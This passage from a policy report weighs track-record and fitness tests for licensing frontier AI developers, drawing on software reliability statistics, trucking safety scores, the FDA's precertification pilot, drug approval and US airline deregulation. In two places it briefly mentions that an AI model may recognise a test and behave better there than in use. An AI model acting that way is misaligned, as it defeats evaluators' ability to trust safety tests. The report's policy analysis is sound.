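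Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a different route. If a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and the observer knows nothing else about it, it has only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. They also considered whether a developer's past successes could justify more confidence. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable product in all *n* of its previous uses, and the observer starts without an opinion about the method, the probability that it will succeed next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After twenty successes, there is still a 1/22 chance, or about 4.5 per cent, that the next product will not be reliable enough. They thought even this estimate was probably too optimistic, because new products are seldom similar enough to the old ones.

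A "success" here means a product that meets its safety target, which is a much higher standard than not having caused a disaster yet. A developer with twenty clean releases may not know how many of them, if any, were successes in this sense.

Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that nobody had a good measure of similarity between software projects. They asked, for example, how similar building an automatic landing system was to building a fly-by-wire control system. The same difficulty arises with AI. If a developer's next model differs from earlier ones in ways that matter for safety, the earlier models' clean records do not count as trials of it. After a single clean trial, the formula gives an upper bound of 95 per cent, so the record proves almost nothing.

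Even a repair can invalidate a good record. Littlewood and Strigini note that an attempt to fix one fault may introduce another, possibly worse, and that only a long run without trouble can restore confidence in the software. AI developers change a model far more between generations than engineers change a program when they fix a bug.

Some things do carry over from one model to the next. These may include the company's managers, its security team and its habit of investigating, or ignoring, odd results. BP's poor handling of warnings at its Texas City refinery was relevant to the Macondo well, even though refining and drilling are very different.

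A developer can also run one model millions of times before releasing it, which gives far more trials than the developer's release history. With three million clean runs, the bound on the chance of failure per run falls to about one in a million. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument after two decades and agreed that faster computers had made very large simulated tests feasible. But they added that the main doubt then becomes whether the test set-up can be trusted. This doubt is serious for AI, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

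Their 1993 paper suggested avoiding the need for such extreme reliability. Under British guidelines for nuclear power plants, engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, which in practice led to separate backup systems. A licensing authority could likewise ask a developer for safeguards that would limit the damage if the model or the developer turned out to be worse than its record suggested. A newcomer could meet that requirement as well as an incumbent could.

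### Lorries, where the past does predict

In some industries a company's record predicts its later accidents reasonably well. The US Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration scores trucking and bus companies on two years of crashes and roadside inspections. It groups violations into categories, such as unsafe driving, working hours and vehicle maintenance, and compares each company with similar ones. In an effectiveness test published in 2014, the agency calculated scores from old data and counted crashes over the following 18 months. The companies that the system would have selected for a warning letter or an investigation had a crash rate about 79 per cent higher than the rest.

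Congress later asked the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine to review the system. *Improving Motor Carrier Safety Measurement* (2017) found the general approach reasonable but criticised the agency for improvising many of the details. It recommended trying a statistical model like those examiners use to mark standardised tests. The model would treat a company's safety culture as a hidden quality, like a pupil's ability, and estimate from the data how much each type of violation reveals about it. The report also called for better data, including on how far companies drive, since lorries that travel farther have more opportunity to crash.

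Prediction works here because crashes are common and one month on the road is much like the next. A careful fleet might expect 10 crashes in a given period and a careless fleet of the same size 18, which is roughly the gap that the effectiveness test found. If an unknown fleet has 18 crashes, the probability that it is careless rises from 50 per cent to about 93. If both fleets were a hundredth of the size, they would expect 0.1 and 0.18 crashes, and a period without a crash would raise the probability that a fleet is careful only from 50 to 52 per cent, a smaller increase than the AI developer gained from twenty clean releases.

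When it comes to catastrophes, frontier developers are like the tiny fleets. They could become more like the large ones if an authority collected good data on precursor events, but it would still have only a handful of companies to learn from. The motor carrier agency could check its scores against thousands of companies' later crashes, whereas an AI authority would have to guess how much weight to give each kind of event and might not discover a wrong guess for years.

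The 79 per cent higher crash rate is also an average for the group, and many companies in it will have no crashes. The agency mainly uses the scores to decide whom to inspect first, and they are good enough for that because an unnecessary inspection causes a careful company only a few days' trouble. Refusing a licence could end the business, so it requires much stronger evidence. New haulage firms have no scores but may start work straight away, and the agency monitors them for their first 18 months and audits their safety management during that time.

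## The US Food and Drug Administration's trial of approving companies instead of products

The motor carrier agency uses a company's record mainly to choose whom to inspect. Between 2017 and 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explored a bolder idea called precertification, which would have let software makers with proven good practices sell some medical products without a separate review of each one. The FDA worked out detailed rules and tried parts of them with companies, but it never precertified any. Some of its reasons were legal and specific to medical devices, while others would apply to any authority that wanted to judge AI developers instead of their models.

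### Why the agency wanted to judge companies

The scheme covered software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a physical device, such as an app that looks for signs of disease in a heart trace. The FDA's ordinary rules date from 1976 and suit hardware, which manufacturers change every few months or years, whereas developers change software every few weeks or months. Much of an application to the FDA also describes how the company writes and tests software in general, so a firm with ten products may submit much the same information ten times.

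Bakul Patel, who led the programme, told MedTech Dive (2018) that the idea came from talking to other regulators about PreCheck, which gives vetted airline passengers quicker security checks. A vetted software maker would likewise get quicker treatment from the FDA, which would monitor its products more closely once they were on sale.

The FDA announced the pilot in July 2017 and chose nine companies that September from more than 100 applicants, according to Applied Clinical Trials. They were Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Alphabet's Verily (FDAnews' *FDA Updates Software Precertification Program* (2018)). The group ranged from some of the world's largest companies to small firms such as Phosphorus and Tidepool, which were new to this kind of regulation. The FDA stopped at nine because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires an agency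 to get White House approval before collecting the same information from ten or more parties.

### What an appraisal involved

The FDA published the plan in January 2019 as *Software Precertification Program*. It set out five "excellence principles": product quality, patient safety, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity responsibility and a proactive culture. Officials would judge whether a company met them by examining twelve areas of its work, including leadership, staffing, risk management, outsourcing and the control of software changes. A company could choose which of its business units to have examined.

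Each appraisal took three or four days. The FDA's team included at least one expert each in software, clinical matters, product review, compliance and business operations. The team talked to the people doing the work and asked for evidence that the company's procedures had results. Companies worked in different ways, so each selected its own measures, which might include complaints, critical defects or the number of bugs that came back after being fixed. The agency stressed that an appraisal was not an audit and that its main purpose was not to look for violations.

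The FDA deliberately held the first appraisals without fixed criteria because it wanted to learn which criteria would be useful. It eventually collected 250 possible indicators and measures and sorted them into nine categories, such as complaints, defects and security. It also noticed that some companies could show only that they followed their procedures, while others could point to occasions when their data had led them to improve a product. This distinction is sensible and an AI authority could use it too, but the FDA never based a passing standard on it.

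### How much a track record would have counted

The 2019 plan had two levels of precertification, both of which required a company to demonstrate all five principles. Level 1 was for companies with a limited track record, including those that had never sold a medical device, and Level 2 was for those with a proven one. The review that a product needed would depend on the company's level and the product's risk.

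| What the software does | New product, Level 1 | New product, Level 2 | Major change, Level 1 | Major change, Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses or treats a critical condition | Lighter review | Lighter review | Lighter review | Lighter review |
| Diagnoses or treats a serious condition | Lighter review | Lighter review | Lighter review | No review |
| Diagnoses or treats a non-serious condition | Lighter review | No review | No review | No review |
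| Only informs decisions about a serious or non-serious condition | No review | No review | No review | No review |

Minor changes would have needed no review at either level. A company's track record would have made a difference in only two of the four risk groups, and no company, whatever its record, could have skipped review of new software that diagnoses or treats a critical or serious condition. A company without a record could still have applied for Level 1, or used the ordinary route, since the scheme was voluntary. Newcomers would have faced a much lower barrier than under the 2024 model bill, which could have denied an applicant a permit because of a low score for reputation.

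Level 2 would still have been valuable. A Level 1 company that made six major changes a year to software for diagnosing a serious condition would have gone through six reviews, while a Level 2 rival with a similar product would have gone through none. In a business that depends on frequent updates, that difference alone could have given the rival an advantage.

Under the plan, even a company with a good reputation could be appraised again after a merger, a major restructuring, a move into a new clinical field or a recurring safety problem. An AI authority would need a similar rule for laboratories that lose the people responsible for their good record.

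### Testing the idea against ordinary review

The FDA set out how it would test the scheme in a companion document with the same main title, *Software Precertification Program* (2019). The scheme depended on the hypothesis that a company's general excellence is a good guide to the quality of each of its products. If that was true, reviewers with an appraisal of the company and a short file on the product should reach the same decision as reviewers with the full file.

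Staff took applications for products that the agency had already reviewed, cut each one down to the parts that a lighter review would include, and added a mock summary of an appraisal of the company. Experienced reviewers generally reported that they could have made a decision from this material, according to the mid-year update from the FDA (2019). But staff had based the summary on visits to the pilot companies and public comments, not on an actual appraisal of each product's maker. The exercise showed that reviewers would find such a summary usable, but it did not show that excellent companies make safe products.

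The next tests used new applications. The FDA appraised the company, and a separate team worked from a reduced file but could ask for more of the full application if something was missing. Every product also went through ordinary review, and only that review determined the outcome, so the experiment put no patients at risk. In *U.S. FDA Update* (2019), Jeff Shuren, the head of the FDA's device centre, said that the agency needed more appraisals before it could draw firm conclusions from the early results.

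The results had become less encouraging by September 2020, when the FDA's *Developing the Software Precertification Program* (2020) reported that reviewers had differed over which hidden parts of the file they needed to reach a comparable outcome. The agency planned to continue with applications it had already authorised, but these could test only whether the lighter route approved good products. A reviewer who approved everything would get a perfect score, so the test also needed products that the FDA had rejected.

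Using ordinary review as the standard also meant that if both routes missed the same fault, the result would count as a success. To find out whether appraisals predict safety, the agency would have had to appraise a mix of good and bad companies, wait, and compare the harm their products did. But all the companies in the pilot were volunteers, and badly run firms rarely volunteer for inspection. The FDA's closing report contains no measure of how closely a company's appraisal matched the quality of its products, so the central hypothesis remained untested.

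### Objections from senators and small companies

Three Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith, wrote to the FDA about the pilot in October 2018 and again about a year later. Their second letter contained 18 questions, MedTech Dive reported. They doubted that appraisals could protect the public or that data collected after a product went on sale would be good enough to reveal problems. They also asked why the agency treated companies' performance indicators as confidential and exempt from freedom of information requests, since patients would have had to trust a company's certificate without seeing the figures behind it.

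In its reply to the first letter, the FDA called the programme critical to sensible oversight of a fast-changing field. It insisted that it had the legal authority to run a pilot, but a spokesperson acknowledged that a permanent programme would need new legislation. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade association, had also pressed the agency to settle what authority it had.

The senators also asked why the FDA would admit companies with little or no experience of medical devices. Brad Thompson, a lawyer who represents device makers, thought the agency had sidestepped that question with "flowery language" about its open-mindedness. The FDA could have answered that, under its own plan, an inexperienced company could skip review only for its lowest-risk new products and still had to pass the appraisal. But this answer would probably not have satisfied the senators, because nobody had shown that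 the appraisal could identify a careful company.

Small companies told the law firm Mintz they worried that an appraisal might take as much time and effort as ordinary review, or more, according to Mintz's *Software Update* (2019). A start-up with one product cannot spread that effort over dozens of products, as a large company can. If an appraisal takes as much effort as two ordinary reviews and halves the effort of each later review, a company must bring out more than four products to gain. Mintz suggested that the FDA could have identified the pilot companies as small, medium or large in its results, which would have shown whether small ones benefited. Citeline's *One Small Step For US FDA, But Maybe A Giant Leap* reported a critic's concern that the programme might give certain companies an unfair advantage.

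### What the agency could not do

The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022 and concluded in its report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), that the scheme was not practical under existing law. The agency could formally use the scheme only for products going through "De Novo" classification, a route for low- or moderate-risk devices with no equivalent on the market. Few products from the nine companies in the pilot qualified, so the FDA could not try the scheme on a broad range. It also could not confine the scheme to the companies it had appraised, because any special rules it wrote for a product would also have applied to later equivalents from companies outside the pilot.

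The agency also had no power to demand extra information. The companies volunteered a lot of it, but in such different forms that officials struggled to develop a consistent method from it. Because the early appraisals had no fixed criteria, their results were not specific enough to support a decision about a product.

Congress could solve the legal problems, but no statute would remove another limit described in the report. Appraisals could not replace the review of each product's clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, and these reviews were especially valuable for novel or higher-risk devices. Even for low-risk products, the FDA needed to do more work to determine when an appraisal alone would be enough. A company with excellent software testing procedures may still build an app that misreads heart traces because the idea behind the app is wrong.

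The FDA still saw some value in appraisals. Officials learned more from data on whether a company's procedures worked than from reading the procedures. They also thought that one examination of the company could cover matters common to all its products, so reviewers could concentrate on what was particular to each. Silverman, who once headed compliance for medical devices at the FDA, argues in *Digital Health Precertification* for reviving the scheme with support from Congress. According to the agency's page on the *Digital Health Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program*, the pilot is complete and a new approach would require a change in the law.

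### Why experienced drug companies may get faster decisions

The FDA does not ordinarily require a company to have a record of good conduct before approving its drug. The company tests the drug on animals and then in several stages of human trials, and officials base their decision on the results. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) note in *An FDA for AI?* that the agency regulates the drug even more than the company. But they add that a company with a good reputation at the agency can have a better chance of approval and can expect a shorter wait.

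Familiar companies can gain this kind of advantage without capturing the regulator. Suppose the regulator approves a drug only when it is at least 95 per cent sure that the drug is safe, which means odds of at least 19 to 1. From past experience, it gives a familiar company's new drug an 80 per cent chance of being safe and an unknown company's drug a 50 per cent chance. The two drugs are equally good, and each round of evidence doubles the odds in favour of safety. The familiar company starts at 4 to 1 and reaches 32 to 1 after three rounds, while the unknown company starts at 1 to 1 and needs five. If a round takes two months, the familiar company waits six months and the newcomer ten, although the regulator has no wish to favour either. Carpenter called this "protection without capture" in the title of a 2004 paper.

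Staff at experienced companies also know what analyses the FDA will want and how to present them, so officials have fewer questions. A newcomer can hire people with that knowledge or let an established company take over its application, because the FDA deals with the drug's "sponsor", the firm that prepares and submits the file, which need not be the firm that discovered the drug. A small laboratory can enter the market this way, though it usually has to share its profits with the established company.

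Carpenter and Ezell do not estimate the size of the advantage, and a simple comparison of waiting times would be hard to interpret because large companies may apply for different kinds of drugs, or for drugs that patients need more urgently. The drugs' safety after approval would be more revealing. In the example, the regulator approves either company's drug when it is about 97 per cent sure the drug is safe, so about 3 per cent of the drugs from each group should later prove unsafe. If familiar companies' drugs proved unsafe much more often, the regulator would have been trusting those companies too much, whether through capture or honest error.

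The four extra months are the same burden on a newcomer whatever the reason for them. An AI authority could reduce the delay by publishing examples of successful applications and answering applicants' questions before they file. It could not eliminate the delay without ignoring useful information about the companies it already knew.

### What carries over to frontier AI

Product approval gives a company a strong reason to behave well. Drug companies make more from new products than from old ones, partly because patents expire, so even a very profitable company will soon need the FDA's approval again. Frontier developers are in a similar position, because their models become outdated within months. Product approval also rests on evidence that a newcomer can produce. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine that its laboratory had checked only for flavour, appearance and fragrance.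 The medicine contained a poison used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people, as *Certified Safe* (2024) recounts. The next year Congress responded by requiring companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but not that their previous drugs had been.

*Certified Safe* proposes a similar system for frontier AI, modelled mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies types of aircraft. A developer would need authorisation before training a model above a large computing threshold. It would have to describe the model, estimate how its abilities would develop, and let the regulator verify its safety and security measures. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would design an experiment to meet each one. The developer would then run the experiments, and the regulator would check the results before allowing release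 under stated conditions.

None of these steps requires a track record, so a newcomer can have its security inspected and its model tested like any other developer. But the regulator and the developer would draw up much of the plan together, and an incumbent that had been through the process five times would know which experiments the regulator was likely to accept. Publishing earlier plans, with sensitive details removed, would give newcomers some of that knowledge.

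The comparison with drugs is weakest on testing. Doctors know most of the ways a drug can harm people and can measure how often they occur. Liver damage, for example, has established tests and statistics. Carpenter and Ezell point out that AI may pose dangers that nobody has imagined, and that a model may behave better during a test than in use. Banks went through stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, but the tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. *Certified Safe* names designing reliable experiments, and a complete list of requirements for them to meet, among the main obstacles to its own plan.

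The scope of an approval is also harder to define for an AI model than for a drug, whose molecule stays the same after the FDA approves it. Customers can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, and either may change the risk. A thief could also use an unreleased model, whereas a drug that fails its trials can sit harmlessly on a shelf. This is one reason *Certified Safe* would begin before training.

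Finally, a drug regulator can see far more of what companies do than an AI regulator can. Companies must register human trials of a new drug with the FDA, and hospitals, doctors and statisticians take part in them. An AI developer can test a model privately and choose what to report. Carpenter and Ezell contrast this with banking, where American government agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022. They think approval may work best in an industry with few firms, because officials can keep track of them. Frontier AI has few developers, which would help a regulator, but keeping the number small would limit competition.

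Even the FDA has trouble holding companies to what they promise in return for approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, whose manufacturers made 85 commitments to carry out further studies. Five years later, they had fulfilled 26 (31 per cent). Precertification relied heavily on such follow-up because it would have replaced some checks before sale with monitoring afterwards. An AI authority that offered trusted developers the same arrangement would need the power to withdraw it as soon as the monitoring data stopped arriving.

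If the authority had good tests of models, it would have little need to judge a developer's past conduct when the developer applies to release one. Inspectors can separately check how well any developer, new or established, guards its model weights. It is harder to inspect whether a developer ran the tests honestly, and a record helps with that. If the authority had repeated a developer's earlier tests and confirmed the results, it could reasonably repeat fewer the next time. It could at first repeat all of a newcomer's tests at public expense, so that the newcomer would be checked more closely but would not be refused or charged more for lacking a record.

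## US airlines: fitness tests with and without protection of incumbents

The United States has licensed airlines company by company since 1938. For the first 40 years, a new airline had to show that it was fit to fly and that the public needed its service. Congress then abolished the need test for domestic routes and kept the fitness test. This change allows a before-and-after comparison that was not possible with the FDA's short pilot.

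### Forty years without a new trunk airline

The *Civil Aeronautics Act* (1938) required every airline to have a certificate from what soon became the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled routes and fares. As the court summarised the law in *United Air Lines, Inc. v. Civil Aeronautics Board* (1946), the Board had to find that an applicant was fit, willing and able to provide the service properly and follow the rules, and that "the public convenience and necessity" required the service. Because the second finding depended on the market rather than the applicant, even a very careful airline could be refused a certificate.

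Existing airlines entered under a grandfather clause, which exempts firms already in business from the conditions set for newcomers. An airline qualified by showing that it had flown scheduled services before the act, according to Wikipedia's *Trunk carrier*. The authorities checked applications, and in March 1940 they refused Condor Air Lines a "grandfather" certificate for a route between Alameda and Monterey in California, the Civil Aeronautics Journal (1940) recorded. But the main long-distance carriers, known as trunk airlines, got theirs. FindLaw (1998) says that there were 16 of them in 1938, and that supporters of the act thought a young industry needed protection and subsidy to develop.

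The Board turned down scores of applications to start new trunk airlines and approved none, and mergers eventually reduced the 16 to ten. It did license some smaller newcomers for local services, often temporarily. In April 1947, after a full hearing that had begun the previous August, it gave Piedmont a three-year certificate and rejected a rival applicant, State Airlines. The two were still in dispute in 1949, when an appeals court heard *State Airlines, Inc. v. Civil Aeronautics Board*.

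By the 1970s the Board dealt only with economic matters, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulated safety. Any safety benefit from the need test was therefore indirect, for instance if protected airlines had more money to spend on maintenance.

### How a hearing could keep a rival out

The Board held long hearings on nearly every request for a route, including requests from airlines it had already licensed. Incumbents could oppose the applicant at these hearings. The Cato Institute says the outcome was often predictable and that the Board refused or restricted more requests than it granted in full.

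The need test gave incumbents plenty of grounds to object. Suppose two airlines have 180,000 seats a year on a route and sell 100,000 tickets. They can tell the Board that the public doesn't need more seats. The applicant may reply that it would charge half as much and attract people who now drive or stay at home, but it can't prove this without flying the route, which it needs the Board's permission to do. The incumbents also have the best data on passengers and costs. Even an objection that fails helps them, because every month of delay protects their sales while the applicant pays lawyers and earns nothing.

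An applicant who lost could expect little help from the courts. In the 1946 case, which was about who should operate a new route, the judges described their role as limited.

The fitness test could favour incumbents too. In 1940, officials found Pan American fit to serve New Zealand, giving great weight to its experience of flying across the Caribbean, the Pacific and the Atlantic. A newcomer could not have matched that experience, but it could at least hire experienced people, whereas it could not create a shortage of seats.

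Senator Edward Kennedy's subcommittee investigated the Board in the mid-1970s. Over 18 months it heard 72 witnesses and sent questionnaires to every airline (Kennedy 1976, *The American Airlines Industry and the Necessity of Deregulation*).

### What Congress removed, and what it kept

President Carter signed the *Airline Deregulation Act* on 24 October 1978. The Act weakened the need test for domestic passenger routes immediately and ended it three years later.

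| Period | What the Board had to find about need | Who had to prove it | Fitness test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1938 to October 1978 | The public required the service | The applicant | Yes |
| October 1978 to end of 1981 | The service was consistent with the public's needs | Opponents had to prove that it was not | Yes |
| From 1982 | Nothing | Nobody | Yes |

The change in the burden of proof mattered at least as much as the change in wording. If neither side could show whether a route needed another airline, the applicant now won instead of losing. Applicants still had to prove that they were fit. Congress also required airlines to remain fit, so the Board could suspend or revoke the certificate of an airline that no longer was. The Board closed at the start of 1985, and the Department of Transportation took over its remaining licensing work.

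Other provisions dealt with delay and unused routes. The Board had 90 days to send an application to a hearing, reject it or start a simpler procedure. If it chose a hearing, officials had 150 days to recommend a decision and the Board had another 90 to make it. If the Board missed the last deadline on a domestic application, the recommendation took effect. If an airline had left a route largely unused and no more than one other airline was flying it, another airline could claim it.

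One transition rule still favoured experienced airlines. In each year from 1979 to 1981, an airline could add one route without passing a need test, provided it had flown passengers under a federal certificate throughout the previous year or had run a fairly large service within a single state. Each incumbent could protect one of its routes a year from this automatic entry. A completely new company had to use the ordinary procedure, but by then its opponents had the harder case to prove.

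### How a company with no flights behind it can pass

A new airline now needs two separate approvals. The Office of the Secretary of Transportation judges whether the company is fit, and the FAA decides whether it can operate safely. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Information Packet on How to Become a Certificated Air Carrier* (2012) explains the three parts of the fitness test, which are the same in the department's current guidance.

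The first is managerial competence. The department examines whether the key people have enough business and aviation experience, and whether the team suits the kind of flying the applicant proposes. Applicants must submit a full employment history for each key person, including any periods of unemployment.

The second is money. An applicant must have enough to cover its costs before the first flight plus three months of normal operation, and may not count expected ticket sales. If an airline will spend $10 million before it opens and $80 million in its first year, it needs $30 million. An independent party such as a bank must confirm that the money is available.

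The third is "compliance disposition", a past-conduct test. The department looks for a history of safety violations or consumer fraud that would put travellers at risk, and for other signs that the company or its people are unlikely to obey the law. Applicants must report pending enforcement cases, recent accidents, and any charges of fraud, felony or anticompetitive practices in the previous ten years. These duties cover the company, its owners and key managers, and other firms in which they have or once had a substantial interest, so somebody who ran a bad airline can't escape its record by starting another. However, an applicant need not report a pending case against a manager's former company if the events happened after the manager had left.

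A company that has never flown can answer "none" to the questions about its own operations and pass the fitness test based on its managers' records. It submits a balance sheet for the period before it opens and confirms later that its aircraft meet the FAA's standards. Founders who know nothing about aviation must hire people who do, but the firm itself needs no experience.

Rivals still have 21 days to object to an application, and the department may send disputed facts to a judge. But on domestic routes, their objections must concern the applicant's fitness, not whether the public already has enough airlines. The department advises applicants to allow at least four months, and longer if someone objects.

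Approval usually comes with limits, so in practice it is often a provisional licence. The department may restrict the number, type or size of aircraft, or grant authority for only a year. An airline that wants to grow beyond its limits must establish its fitness again, and every new airline must file a progress report after its first year.

An airline that the department finds fit still needs a certificate from the FAA before it can fly. The FAA separately checks the airline's manuals, aircraft, facilities and staff. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Issuing or denying a certificate*, it can certify only an applicant that holds any economic authority it needs, and the department's approval takes effect only once the FAA has given its own. An airline therefore has to pass both reviews, whereas the FDA's precertification scheme would have let a good appraisal of the company replace some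 product reviews.

The fitness test has stopped companies. In *Boston-Maine Airways Corp. v. United States Department of Transportation* (2009), a federal appeals court upheld a finding against an airline whose managers knew, or should have known, about a "glaring compliance deficiency". The court did not have to consider the airline's finances.

It is harder to say how well the fitness test predicts safety. In 1992 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed some air taxi operators that had lost their certificates. Air taxis are exempt from the test, and GAO found that financial trouble and a poor attitude to compliance had contributed to some of these operators' violations. This suggests that the test covers the right things. But the review was small and included only operators that had failed, so it can't show how many operators with the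 same problems flew safely.

### What happened to entry and accidents

Many new airlines entered the market. From 1990 to 1994, 79 airlines with five years' experience or less flew scheduled services, according to GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1996). Most flew small aircraft, but 29 used planes with more than 30 seats or an equivalent cargo capacity. The Cato Institute reported that the old trunk airlines' market share fell rapidly after 1978.

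Since the fitness test applied before and after 1978, it can't have been what kept new trunk airlines out for 40 years. The need test and the way the Board applied it are a much better explanation. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because officials could have interpreted "fit" more generously after 1978, and the economy and the aircraft changed too.

Ending the need test did not make entry easy either. According to Kleit (1991), mergers in the mid-1980s left about eight major airlines, and critics disputed the government's view that the threat of new entrants would keep fares down. *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?* (Borenstein and Rose, 2014) also discusses the market power of dominant airlines, but finds little reason to second-guess deregulation.

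Accidents did not surge after deregulation. Congress had declared that deregulation should not lower safety and had ordered yearly reports on the subject. Two decades later, GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1999) described the US accident rate as relatively constant over that period. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because better aircraft might have lowered the rate if nothing else had changed.

The FAA cut its inspection force by 250 between 1981 and 1983, while the number of airlines was growing, according to GAO's 1987 report *Aviation Safety*. The FAA gave priority to certifying new airlines while existing ones were having trouble complying with safety rules. An AI authority that opened the market without hiring more inspectors could make the same mistake, leaving both incumbents and newcomers with less supervision.

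### Were the newcomers more dangerous?

GAO's 1996 study compared airlines in their first five years with older ones. It covered every airline that flew scheduled domestic services between 1990 and 1994 and reported its departures. An "accident" was an event in which someone died or was seriously injured, or the aircraft was badly damaged. An "incident" was a less serious event that affected or could have affected safety, such as an engine malfunction. GAO excluded incidents that airlines clearly couldn't control, such as lightning strikes.

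| Per 100,000 departures | New, large aircraft | Established, large aircraft | New commuter | Established commuter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 1.35 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Incidents | 11.50 | 5.13 | 7.61 | 5.80 |
| FAA enforcement actions | 64.27 | 7.78 | 6.97 | 6.21 |
| Total departures | 295,637 | 33.5 million | 1.9 million | 16.9 million |

Overall, new airlines had 0.60 accidents per 100,000 departures, about two-thirds more than the established airlines' 0.36. Part of the difference comes from the kind of flying. Commuter airlines, which mostly flew small aircraft, made 86 per cent of the new airlines' departures but only 34 per cent of the established airlines'. Among established airlines, the commuter airlines had the higher accident rate. If the new airlines had matched the established airlines' accident rate for each type of flying, they would have had about 9.5 accidents.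 They had 13, or 37 per cent more, but chance alone would produce 13 or more about one time in six.

The figure for new airlines with large aircraft is more worrying. They had four accidents, compared with the 0.9 expected at the established airlines' rate. At that rate, the probability of four or more is only about 1.3 per cent. But three of the 29 airlines had all four accidents.

Incidents are better evidence because there were many more of them. After the same adjustment for the type of flying, new airlines had about 43 per cent more incidents than expected (176 instead of 123), a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. But some airlines may not have reported all their incidents, and GAO could not say whether new or established ones reported more fully.

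The eightfold gap in enforcement actions exaggerates the difference between new and established airlines, because the FAA inspected the new ones more often. It inspected new airlines with large aircraft once every 20 departures and established ones once every 66, so it had more than three times as many chances per departure to find a violation. Even per inspection, the new airlines had about two and a half times as many enforcement actions.

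The Department of Transportation and the FAA objected that the numbers for new airlines were too small for a fair comparison. GAO replied that it had counted every event, not a sample. A complete count is enough to describe those five years, but an authority deciding whether to admit the next newcomer wants to know the underlying risk, and chance can distort that estimate even when every event is counted. In their fourth year, for example, new airlines with large aircraft had five incidents in 14,826 departures, or 34 per 100,000. With one fewer incident, the rate would have been 27.

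In their first year, new commuter airlines had a slightly lower incident rate than established commuters. Their rate doubled by the third year and fell below the established rate again by the fifth. FAA officials suggested that fleets had grown faster than the airlines could train staff and maintain aircraft. The later fall may partly reflect weak airlines closing before their fifth year, rather than survivors improving. Even so, an authority that monitored new airlines closely for only their first few months would have missed the most dangerous period.

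More than half the new airlines had no incidents, and 42 per cent faced no enforcement action. Being new was therefore a reason to inspect an airline more closely, but a poor reason to refuse it entry. GAO recommended inspections and warned against concluding that new airlines were unsafe.

### ValuJet

On 11 May 1996 a plane belonging to ValuJet, an airline less than three years old, crashed and killed all 110 people on board. The accident came after the period GAO studied, so the rates above don't include it.

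ValuJet had started in October 1993 with two aircraft and had 47 about two years later. The FAA found 35 violations in a detailed inspection in October 1994. In the two most serious, ValuJet had flown one aircraft with broken cargo door locks and another more than 140 times with a leaking hydraulic line. It paid a fine of $8,500 for those two. The FAA found 58 violations in a second detailed inspection in September 1995 and began a special review in February 1996. The review's preliminary report, dated 6 May, five days before the crash, listed 130 findings.

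The old need test would probably have kept ValuJet out, as opponents of open entry could reasonably point out, but it would also have kept out the careful newcomers, without examining how any of them maintained their aircraft. A test of past conduct could not have helped in 1993, when ValuJet had no record. By late 1994 it had a bad one, but the FAA did not act firmly enough on the evidence it had collected. Through 1994 ValuJet's incident rate was 40 per cent above the average for new airlines with large aircraft, yet the FAA inspected it only about a third as often as the group.

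If ValuJet had needed permission to expand beyond ten aircraft, officials might have been forced to decide what to do about its violations before it reached 47. They used a limit of this kind after ValuJet agreed to suspend operations in June 1996. When it resumed on 30 September, it could start with no more than nine aircraft and add up to six in the following days. The FAA's review, published that month, recommended closer surveillance of every new airline for at least its first five years.

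### How far the comparison carries over to AI

Amodei compared frontier models with aircraft to argue for testing them before release. Airline licensing is a more useful comparison for deciding which companies may build them. An AI law could bring back the need test by telling officials to consider whether another frontier developer would serve the national interest. Incumbents could then argue at a hearing that the country already had enough laboratories, or that one more would speed up a dangerous race. A newcomer couldn't rebut either argument by showing that it was careful. If legislators share the worry about a race, they would do better to limit the number of licences openly, for incumbents too, than to leave the decision to hearings that incumbents are better placed to win.

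A fitness test would be harder to run for AI than for airlines. A new airline can buy aircraft of a type that other companies have flown for years and hire pilots and mechanics with standard licences, so the main unknown is whether it can manage them. A new AI developer builds a model that nobody has used before, and there is no standard qualification for the person in charge of its safety. An authority could still check the managers' records for fraud, broken safety rules and false statements, but it would learn less from a clean record about what they were going to build than it would with an airline.

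The airline authorities could also learn from experience. GAO had data on 201 accidents and 2,879 incidents from more than 50 million departures, and the accident figures for new airlines were still barely clear enough to interpret. Frontier AI has no comparable data, so an authority would depend on reports of near misses for the kind of warning that ValuJet's violations gave.

Limits on growth seem the easiest part to copy, with computing power or the number of users in place of aircraft, but an AI authority would have to set them without knowing how much harm they would prevent. An airline with nine aircraft can endanger only the people on board and those beneath its flight paths, while a model with few users can still do great harm if somebody steals it.

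## How government contracting and banking admit firms with no record

When a new airline has no record, US regulators examine its managers. US government contracting officials treat a missing record as neither good nor bad. British bank regulators check the people in charge of a new bank, and can then let it open on a very small scale while it finishes getting ready.

### Bidders with no history

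Under *Subpart 42.15* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the US government's main rulebook for buying, agencies record how a company performed on earlier contracts so that officials can use the information when the company bids again. Agencies have traditionally graded such things as quality, punctuality and cost control on a five-step scale from "exceptional" to "unsatisfactory". A contractor gets up to 14 days to comment, and a more senior official reviews any disagreement. DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 15* (2026) directs Pentagon buyers to evaluate past performance in negotiated purchases of services or information technology worth more than $1 million.

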